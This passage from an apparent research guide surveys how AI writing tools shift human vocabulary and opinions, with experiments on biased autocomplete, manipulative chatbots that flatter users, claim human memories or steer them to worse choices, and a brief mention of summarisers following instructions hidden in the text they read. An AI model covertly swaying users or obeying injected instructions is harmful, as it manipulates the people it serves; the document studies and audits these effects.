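The second test used false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT. For 28 such dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before the real release, the trend in use of the words most characteristic of ChatGPT showed practically no change. Their use began to grow faster only once the false date reached the real one.

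### The rise and fall of "delve"

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasters used "delve" about 44% more than the control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). The increase was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, although the education result was not quite statistically significant. The increase was only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and sports podcasters used the word slightly less than predicted.

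The gap peaked around mid-2024. In the last six months of the data, use of "delve" was 15% below its counterfactual level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample.

"Delve" was already notorious as an AI word when the researchers chose it, so the results for other words matter too. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of scores, 28 rose relative to their controls and eight fell. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were large enough to be credible. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than predicted.

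*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of unscripted speech, also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words, but suggests that language models may have amplified changes already under way. Such changes are unlikely to fully explain the podcast results, because each control matched the word's earlier growth and the trend changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. A more serious worry is that ChatGPT might also have affected the donors, in which case the controls don't accurately show what would have happened without it. The podcast study also can't show how any particular podcaster picked up a word. They might have used ChatGPT, read a paper it had edited, or heard the word from a guest.

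### An experiment with synonyms

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant had to identify the picture and then describe it aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, so that some participants, chosen at random, got a chatbot that always wrote "mug", for instance, and others got one that always wrote "cup".

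During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures for a future human player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

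Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the final tests took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts even a day. The result also may not extend to words that favour one side of an issue. Nobody has much reason to resist the word "mug", but a tenant might be less willing to adopt "rent adjustment" instead of "rent increase".

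### Counting excess words

Words that an AI uses unusually often can become more common in written text without people adopting them, because the AI may have written the text. Written text is therefore poor evidence of changes in people's own vocabulary, but it is useful for estimating how much text the AI has helped to produce.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts a method from studies of the COVID pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The paper applies this method to the words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, it extends the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain the word. The word's excess frequency is the actual share minus the predicted share.

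The word "potential", for example, appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted. If AI caused the whole excess, it helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain "potential". The researchers therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one of 291 rarer marker words, which gave an excess of 13.6 points. A separate set of ten common words gave 13.4, so they put the minimum at 13.5%.

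The kinds of words that became more common hint at the cause. In 2021, nearly all the words with a large excess were about research topics, such as "remdesivir", a drug for COVID. In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, such as "showcasing", which a new research topic wouldn't explain. Kobak and colleagues still couldn't separate text edited by AI from text by people who had picked up AI's style, though they think the effect of people picking up the style is much smaller.

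### Estimating the AI share of a mixture

An auditor who knows how often an AI uses a word can estimate its share of the text instead of just a minimum. The method treats the text as a mixture. If a word appears in a share $h$ of human texts and a share $a$ of AI texts, and AI wrote a share $\alpha$ of all texts, the word should appear in a share

$$f = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{f-h}{a-h}$$

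Suppose a word appears in 2% of human texts, 10% of AI texts and 3.2% of the texts the auditor has collected. The estimated AI share is

$$\alpha = \frac{0.032-0.02}{0.10-0.02} = \frac{0.012}{0.08} = 15\%$$

The excess frequency in this example is 1.2 percentage points, so the previous method would give a minimum less than a tenth as large as this estimate. With 10,000 texts, random variation alone gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%.

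Combining many words makes the estimate more precise. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for reviews that researchers write of papers submitted to AI conferences. To get AI examples, they gave a language model the same instructions as the human reviewers. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in the AI reviews and in human reviews from before ChatGPT, and chose the $\alpha$ that maximises

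$$\sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of finding the adjectives of sentence $i$ in human writing, and $Q(x_i)$ is the probability of finding them in AI writing. The researchers tested the method on mixtures they had made, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. In reviews for the ICLR conference, the estimated share of sentences substantially modified by AI rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards. The 1.6% is presumably error, so other estimates that small may be error too. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant increase.

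The same approach works outside universities. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by August 2024, AI had written or substantially changed 17.7% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. The figure for United Nations press releases reached 13.7%.

### How the estimates go wrong

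Mixture estimates depend heavily on the AI examples used. If the word in the earlier calculation appeared in 6% of AI texts instead of 10%, the estimated share would double to 30%. This matters in practice because different models and prompts produce different vocabulary. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two earlier studies that applied the method to the same computer science abstracts and estimated AI shares of 18% and 35%.

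Their own method doesn't need AI examples. A word can't appear in more than 100% of AI texts, so replacing $a$ with 1 gives a minimum for the AI share:

$$\alpha \geq \frac{f-h}{1-h}$$

This minimum is close to the true share if nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one marker, so they used large sets of marker words. For December 2025, they estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance. This figure includes papers that AI edited only in part, so it isn't comparable with the shares of sentences above.

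The human baseline also has to suit the people under study. If one group of tenants has always used the marker word in 2.5% of its messages, and the auditor applies the citywide figure of 2%, the group will appear to have an AI share of about 6% even if none of its members use AI. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checked for this in scientific papers by estimating the AI share for each country and field twice, once with a shared baseline and once with the group's own. It also applied the test to papers from 2021, when the AI share should have been close to zero.

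### Trends in behaviour

An AI feature can change what people do in a channel without changing their vocabulary. If summaries make tenants feel that they have already read the chat, they may stop replying to each other. An auditor could follow four indicators:

| Indicator | One way to measure it | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reply rate | Share of messages that get a human reply within two days | Holidays |
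| Range of topics | Effective number of topics | A big news story |
| Who contacts whom | Share of messages between tenants of different buildings | A new building joining the app |
| Leaving | Share of one month's active members who post nothing in the next three | People moving house |

The effective number of topics is $\exp(-\sum_k s_k \ln s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the share of messages about topic $k$. Four equally popular topics give a value of 4. If one grows to 70% of messages and the others shrink to 10% each, the value drops to about 2.6, although tenants still discuss all four.

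**Reply rates** correlated with estimated AI use in the study of conference reviews. Liang and colleagues found that people who replied less to the papers' authors wrote reviews with a higher estimated AI share, but overwork could explain both. More activity isn't necessarily a good sign. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), AI tools on a discussion platform increased participation and the volume of content, but people thought the quality was lower.

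**The range of topics** is harder to measure, and researchers have mostly measured how similar texts are in meaning instead. Liang and colleagues estimated that reviews contained more AI text when they resembled the other reviews of the same paper. In the study of ChatGPT conversations described earlier, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after some model updates.

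**Who contacts whom** changed in two of the experiments already described. Huq and colleagues found that AI suggestions affected how people sorted themselves into discussion groups, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Neither experiment tracked a whole population over time, and none of the five studies cited for these three indicators measured replies or contacts in private chats.

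### Whether ChatGPT emptied online forums

Studies disagree about whether people posted less in online forums after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists estimates ranging from a 25% fall in activity on the programming site Stack Overflow to no decline.

One study compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is less likely to replace other members. To avoid seasonal effects, it compared the six months after the chatbot's release with the same calendar months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

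Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in the published studies, because different kinds of community had been growing or shrinking at different rates for years. Communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had already been shrinking by about 18% a year before the release. An auditor who looked only at the launch date would have found an apparent 18.3% drop in posts, which was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and wrongly attributed it to ChatGPT.

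The total number of posts could also hold steady while AI posts replace human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this by comparing average scores from an AI-text detector, so that any constant error would cancel out. The share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, too little to conceal the declines reported elsewhere. They counted posts rather than following individual accounts, partly to protect people in forums about grief and abuse, so they can't say how many members left. Their main comparison also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

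Separating users by type can reveal changes that the total hides. After ChatGPT's release, people who had mainly asked questions on Stack Overflow asked fewer and answered more, while those who had mainly answered questions answered fewer, according to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026).

Researchers can also study what happens when a community restricts AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) reports that members of Stack Exchange forums asked 13% more questions after a ban on AI-generated content. The number of answers per question didn't change, and a smaller share of questions got an accepted answer in the expected time. A ban also signals that a forum's answers come from people, so these changes aren't necessarily the reverse of AI's earlier effects.

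### Style and opinion

"Delve" and the marker words in scientific papers don't favour either side of any issue, so their rise shows that an AI shaped how people talk or write, but not that it pushed their opinions in any direction. To look for a directional bias, an auditor has to track wording that does favour a side, such as "rent adjustment" over "rent increase", or score the stance of messages with the same classifier over the whole period. A shift in either measure could still have another cause, since tenants might use softer words because their rents have become more reasonable.

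Style is still useful for finding out where an AI's output is spreading. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news text, and not only in English, while matched comparison words had not. The best features to monitor are ones that used to be stable. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on how people use computers. Most features of the papers were already changing before language models arrived. The use of "I" and "we", for instance, has roughly doubled since the 1980s. Word choice had long been stable, so a sudden change in it is much easier to interpret.

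### Fading markers

Markers can stop working once people know about them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT in March and April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think scientists were still using AI but removing the words that might reveal it. They argue that a new model is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drop began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May.

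But models change, and an auditor who doesn't update the AI examples can mistake a new model's word choices for a decline in AI use. When Yakura and colleagues had models edit scientific abstracts from one archive, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds of "delve" by a factor of about 380, while GPT-5 slightly reduced them. Suppose the AI share in the earlier mixture stays at 15%, but a new model uses the marker word in 4% of its texts instead of 10%. The word will then appear in 2.3% of all texts, and the old formula will give an AI share of just under 4%. Changes like this may help explain why the estimates for complaints and press releases levelled off from late 2023. Liang and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI use had stopped growing or AI text had become harder to recognise.

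Geng and Trotta recommend monitoring common words, which people are less likely to avoid. These include words that AI uses unusually rarely, such as "is" and "are". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) instead tracks sentences that contrast two opposing ideas. An auditor could also keep the list of markers secret and publish only its hash, so that others can later confirm that nobody changed the list after seeing the results. These precautions help little if a new model writes differently, so the auditor has to measure the habits of each new model.

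The loss of a clean human baseline is harder to fix. Holzwarth and colleagues predict what people would have written in 2025 by extending trends from 2018 to 2022, and they acknowledge that this becomes less reliable every year. Some people unconsciously copy AI style and others avoid it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. The error could be large. If a set of markers appears in 96% of papers and the predicted human figure is 80%, the estimated AI share is at least 80%. But if people's habits have changed so that the true human figure is 90%, the minimum drops to 60%.

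The podcast study suggests that AI has influenced unscripted speech too, so recording such speech doesn't solve the problem. If developers train new models on it, the influence could reinforce itself, as in the lock-in argument. Surveys provide a partial check because they don't depend on word frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates are roughly consistent with a mid-2025 survey they cite, in which over 70% of responding researchers said they used AI for help with writing. But people may understate their use, and they can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

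## Running user studies that reveal influence people do not notice

To find out whether a tool changes people's minds, an auditor has to run an experiment with people. Trend monitoring can show only that a population's language has changed, and a paired audit can show only that a tool favours one side. If the tenants' app suggests how to finish each sentence, and its suggestions favour the landlords' view of a proposed rent freeze, an experiment can test whether tenants who write with the app come to share that view.

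### Why asking people is not enough

Asking tenants whether the tool had influenced them would be much quicker but unreliable, because they don't know what they would have thought without it, and their answers depend partly on whether they liked what it suggested. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), about 1,000 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, using an AI that argued for one side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the AI noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Yet those who agreed were more likely to say it had affected their argument (34%, compared with about 20%).

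Asking people how their views have changed can miss part of the change, because the AI can also affect what they remember believing. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants what they had believed before the discussion. The AI had shifted these recollections by 0.14 standard deviations.

The question can also distort the answer. A tenant who is asked "Was the assistant biased?" may look back and find a bias they hadn't noticed, or may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect.

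### A design that does not rely on noticing

A better study measures opinions directly and compares people who were given different tools at random. For the tenants, it would have five steps:

1. Several weeks beforehand, ask tenants what they think of the rent freeze, among questions about other subjects.
2. Randomly assign each tenant to write a post about it without AI, with suggestions that favour the freeze, with suggestions that oppose it, or after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments.
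3. Ask for their opinions again, still among unrelated questions.
4. Only then ask whether the suggestions favoured one side and whether they had any influence.
5. Ask for their opinions once more several weeks later.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their later opinions is probably due to the tool. Researchers need a group without AI because writing about an issue and following the news can also change people's minds. The fixed list helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of writing with the AI. If tenants who only read the list change their minds just as much, the app's effect probably comes from the arguments.

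The study also has to measure awareness, but comparing people who noticed the bias with people who didn't won't show whether noticing protects them. Jakesch and colleagues found that people notice a bias more often when they disagree with it, so the two groups differ in opinion from the start. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing awareness as well, for instance by warning half of the participants.

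### The autocomplete experiments

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States, about a third of whom wrote without AI. The rest typed into a copy of a Reddit page, where GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In a hidden prompt, the researchers instructed GPT-3 to explain why social media was good for society, or why it was bad. According to judges who rated the sentences, people who wrote with GPT-3 were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its assigned side.

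In the survey that followed, 45% of people who had used the favourable AI said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The AI shifted the opinions people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations but the opinions they gave in the survey by only about 0.2. An auditor who looked only at messages would therefore overestimate how far people's own views had moved.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

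In the first experiment, 1,485 participants each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had told GPT-3.5 to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. All participants then gave their opinions on testing and several unrelated topics.

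On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the AI ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The average would shift by the same amount if roughly one person in eight switched from a firm no to a firm yes, or if half of them moved by one point. The AI's suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list.

About 30% of the people using the AI accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. This finding is a little less certain than the overall result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But the people who rejected them probably tended to disagree with the AI, which would make the shift look smaller.

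The second experiment randomly assigned each of 1,097 participants one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who used GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's position, while the control group did not move.

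According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. At most about a quarter therefore recognised the bias, though the question isn't ideal, because someone could find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Asking "Which side did the suggestions favour, if any?" would be clearer.

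The experiments don't show why people's opinions moved. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The AI's arguments may also have come to mind more easily. The comparison with the fixed list suggests that writing with the AI matters, but people saw the list before they started writing and the suggestions while they wrote, so timing could explain some of the difference.

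### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation.

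The researchers could have missed a small benefit from the warning. If they divided the 1,097 participants equally among four groups, each had about 274 people. By the earlier sample-size formula, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.24 standard deviations. Measuring opinions beforehand makes the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to rule out a slight benefit.

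The result also applies only to general warnings. Knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't tell writers which of their ideas came from it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion to work.

### Writers who approve text that misrepresents them

An AI can also misrepresent people without changing their opinions. To test for this, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked readers what the writers seemed to think. Their main study had four steps:

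1. In the UK, 1,501 adults gave their views on three political proposals each, as a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a paragraph.
2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph based on one of these.
3. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.
4. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that an AI might have written some of them.

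Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

When writers used AI, readers rated them 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The writers also seemed friendlier, less angry and better educated. These figures include the writers' edits and leave out cases where the writers preferred their own version, so they describe text that people might plausibly have sent. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate.

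The exaggeration went in both directions, so this is shaping rather than covert manipulation. A tool that did the same in the tenants' chat could still make the tenants look more divided than they are. The low rate of editing also gives some support to the earlier network simulations' assumption that people accept the AI's edits. An auditor can't take a writer's approval as proof that a message says what the writer thinks.

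In two further experiments, readers trusted the writers of AI-assisted text with more money in a game and found the text more persuasive than unassisted text, especially when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. But the AI changed these impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the advantage of assisted text in those cases may partly reflect the poor quality of the paragraph it was compared with.

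### Why ignorance is not the whole explanation

The writers may not have known that AI could distort their opinions, so Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers. Some of them had to acknowledge a disclaimer before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. One disclaimer said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing them. Another mentioned only that AI makes writing seem clearer and more relevant, and a third mentioned all four effects.

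None of the disclaimers reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI's text. If people had accepted the text mainly because they didn't know about the distortion, those told about it should have edited more.

Writers may instead accept a distortion they dislike because they value the rest of the text. In the main study, they rated the idea of AI making their writing clearer at 81 out of 100 on average, but rated the idea of it making their politics seem more extreme at only 35. In a later experiment, the researchers generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to match the writer's stance most closely. This reduced the exaggeration by 55% but made the text seem less clear and confident. Writers preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

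This fits the idea of a trade-off, but participants were probably still unaware of some changes. A tenant may know that AI tends to exaggerate and still overlook that "I'm worried about the cost" has become "This plan is unaffordable". The disclaimers didn't point out changes like this, and participants had little reason to look for them because nobody was going to hold them to what the paragraph said.

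Smith and colleagues gave much more specific warnings, which reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. The first warning appeared after the AI's third reply. From then on, participants could open any reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might affect them. The result suggests that timely, detailed warnings can work where general ones fail, but the studies aren't directly comparable because these participants were asking a chatbot for advice instead of writing with one. A participant who has just been told that a chatbot is manipulative can also guess what the researchers hope to find.

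A real warning system would also have less information than the one in the experiment, which learned the AI's tactic from the AI's own plan. When two of the researchers labeled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

A warning might protect people without helping them recognise manipulation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *AI Watchdog*. They asked 150 people in the United States to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had a lower Google rating than the alternative. At others, it flattered the user or claimed to have human memories.

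Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. The researchers recorded how often participants did what the chatbot steered them towards, and afterwards asked them how much manipulation they thought had occurred. Each of the five groups had 30 people. In two groups, an animated dog barked during the conversation when the separate AI controlling it detected manipulation.

| Help received | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages flagged |
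|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a practice exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only dismissible warnings led to a statistically significant drop in how often people chose what they were steered toward. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. But none of the interventions significantly increased people's awareness of manipulation or how often they flagged it, and 80% of all participants flagged no manipulative messages. People can apparently get better at resisting manipulation without getting better at pointing it out.

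Noticing a tactic didn't always lead participants to resist it either. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic (14% of the time), yet they followed its suggestion in 73% of those cases overall.

The study is too small to rank the interventions. The dismissible warnings reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28, so their true effect could be no larger than the briefings' estimated reduction of about 12 points. The dismissible warnings and those that required a reply did not differ significantly, so there isn't good evidence that requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

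Flagging may also understate what people noticed, because it took an extra click and there was little point in flagging a message after the dog had barked at it. The awareness question doesn't have these problems, but it measured people's general impression after a long conversation.

The warnings may have made people suspicious of everything, since they appeared about four times per person on messages where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. An auditor should check whether warned participants also reject more good suggestions. If they do, some of the apparent protection is a reluctance to follow advice.

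All five groups used the manipulative chatbot, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how much the manipulation affected people. Some participants would have followed the same suggestions from an honest chatbot. Measuring the effect of the manipulation would require a sixth group whose chatbot offered the same choices neutrally.

### Short exposures and lasting change

Most of these experiments exposed people to AI only briefly. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the task took 5.9 minutes on average, and the opinion survey came straight after the writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects, so it isn't clear whether the shift would last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

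A simple calculation shows why a delayed follow-up matters. Suppose each day's use of a biased tool pushes opinion by an amount $a$, and a share $\delta$ of the accumulated shift fades before the next day. The shift then levels off at

$$S = \frac{a}{\delta}$$

With a daily push of 0.05 points, the long-run shift is 0.5 points if 10% fades each day, but only 0.1 points if half does. An experiment that measures opinions immediately after one session can estimate the push $a$ but not the fading rate $\delta$. The calculation also assumes that every session has the same effect, but people might stop paying attention to the suggestions or grow to trust them more.

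To study repeated use, researchers can collect each person's own answer before showing them the AI's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* did this in a task where people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. In each of 300 rounds, participants answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change theirs. They switched in about 33% of the rounds where the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never where it matched. Changes in their first answers over time can show whether they have absorbed the AI's bias. The researchers had first recorded 150 rounds without AI, in which a slight initial bias disappeared with practice. With a shorter baseline, they could have mistaken that change for an effect of the AI.

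Some people won't return for a delayed follow-up. If opponents of the AI's position found its suggestions annoying and dropped out, the remaining group would look more persuaded than it was. The auditor should compare how many people dropped out of each group and what opinions those people held at the start.

Online samples may also react differently from a channel's real users. Jakesch and colleagues recruited paid participants through a research website, and six in ten leaned liberal. Paid participants may accept suggestions to finish sooner. The AI had a larger effect on the writing of those who finished quickly, but it still had a clear effect on people who took four to six minutes. Someone writing to their landlord might read a suggestion more carefully than a paid participant would, or might be too tired to read it.

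The tools in these experiments were probably also more biased than most real ones. In the social media study, 86% of the full sentences the AI suggested supported its assigned side, because the researchers wanted to test whether such influence was possible. Participants then gave their opinions without hearing from friends or opponents who might have changed their minds back.

These limits make it hard to predict the effect on an election. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change an outcome. That may be true in a very close race, but a short-lived shift in opinion about school testing doesn't show that a writing tool would change 20,000 votes. A stronger test would give the tool to randomly chosen people in the channels they ordinarily use for several months, and measure their behavior as well as their stated opinions.

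### Consent and debriefing

An auditor who manipulates people to study manipulation needs a good reason and their agreement. Facebook's emotional-contagion study, published in 2014, is the standard example of what can go wrong. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from people's feeds in an experiment on 689,003 users. Its data scientist Adam Kramer and two academics then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

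People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effects were only about 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts can't establish whether people felt differently or just copied the tone around them.

Nobody had asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, said its ethics board hadn't needed to review the experiment because Facebook had conducted it.

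Defenders replied that companies constantly test changes to their feeds, and that punishing one for publishing its results would encourage the others to keep theirs secret. That is a reasonable concern, but agreeing to use a website doesn't mean agreeing to have someone try to alter your mood. Facebook also couldn't know which users were already depressed.

Researchers can get meaningful consent without revealing everything. They can tell participants that the study involves AI text that may be one-sided and that they will learn the details at the end. This is less likely to ruin the experiment than researchers might fear, at least for autocomplete, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that even an explicit warning didn't reduce the shift. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that disclosing specific tactics during the task would have a much larger effect.

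Telling people about the autocomplete bias afterwards didn't help either, so explaining the deception in a debriefing after the task may not undo the influence. Researchers should also present arguments for the other side, measure opinions again, and check at the delayed follow-up that no shift in opinion remains. If they have any doubt that they can reverse an effect, they should choose a topic where a changed opinion is unlikely to hurt anyone.

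Smith and colleagues debriefed participants in two stages. They first revealed the AI's hidden aim and asked participants to rate its advice again, then explained the whole study. Adding a question about the original belief after the first stage would show whether revealing the aim had reversed the shift in belief. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about.

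Consent is hardest to arrange when a study runs in a live channel, because the study also affects people who never joined it. If ten tenants agree to test a biased writing tool in a chat of 50, the other 40 will read its output. The Zurich researchers had this problem on a much larger scale. Jakesch and colleagues avoided it by using a copy of a discussion page, where nobody outside the study would read the posts. An auditor who needs real conversations can set up a separate chat in which everyone has agreed to take part.

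## Deciding whether an alarm shows manipulation

An alarm from any of the tests described so far can have an innocent cause. Suppose the chart of tenants' complaints crosses its threshold a month after the messaging app updates its AI summaries. The new summaries may play down complaints, which could discourage tenants from making them. But a server fault, a cut in rents or a mistake in the auditor's classifier could raise the same alarm.

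### Five checks, in order

1. Reproduce the finding.
2. Rule out faults and outside events.
3. Locate the component responsible.
4. Identify who could have changed that component.
5. Consider intent.

The auditor tries to reproduce the finding with fresh data, because the original alarm may have been due to chance. To rule out faults and outside events, the auditor also checks whether messages about everyday topics such as buses and lost keys changed too, and whether the change began or ended with an outage, a holiday or a news story.

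Investigators can locate the component by following a message through the app. If the full chat contains every complaint but the summary leaves some out, delivery is working and the summariser is the likely cause. The omissions could come from its model, its prompt or a filter. Removing one instruction at a time, as in the audit of Grok's explanations, can narrow this down.

The app's staff or the company that supplies the model could have changed the summariser. An outsider might also have done it, since a language model sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text it is summarising.

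Intent comes last because a motive is weak evidence by itself. A landlord benefits from softened complaints whether or not they arranged them. The app company can switch off the summariser as soon as it knows the summariser is softening the complaints, even if it hasn't established intent.

### The probability that an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if real manipulation is rare. Suppose that 2% of suspected cases are real, and that a test catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The probability that a positive result is right is

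$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.016}{0.065} \approx 25\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 suspected cases, along with the effect of a second test that has the same error rates.

| Cases remaining | Real | Not real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected cases | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Positive on one test | 160 | 490 | 25% |
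| Positive on two independent tests | 128 | about 25 | 84% |
| Positive on two tests, when the second repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms | 128 | 294 | 30% |

If the second independent test is negative instead, the probability falls to about 6%.

The probability that a positive result is right depends heavily on the share of suspected cases that are real, which nobody knows. If that share were 10%, a single positive would be right 64% of the time. If it were 0.2%, even two independent positives would leave the probability of manipulation at about 34%.

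Two tests are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Tests that share data fail this condition. If a public holiday reduced complaints in one week, two classifiers that score that week's messages will both show a drop. Tests that share an AI judge fail it too, even on new messages, because a judge that mistakes polite complaints for praise will keep doing so. Two different judges may not help much if they were trained on similar text.

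An auditor can measure the problem by running both tests on cases known to be innocent, such as weeks before the AI feature existed. Two independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate should both raise an alarm in only 0.25% of these cases. If both raise an alarm in 3%, the last row of the table applies. A better second test would use a different kind of evidence. For example, after an alarm about falling complaints, the auditor could run a paired audit of the summariser.

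### The blocked "Epstein" messages on TikTok

In January 2026, when TikTok stopped some users from sending a certain name, many people immediately assumed it was deliberate. On January 22, the company had announced a deal that moved most of its US operations to a new joint venture. One of the lead investors was Oracle, the technology company run by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Donald Trump. Early on January 25, the app began to malfunction across the United States.

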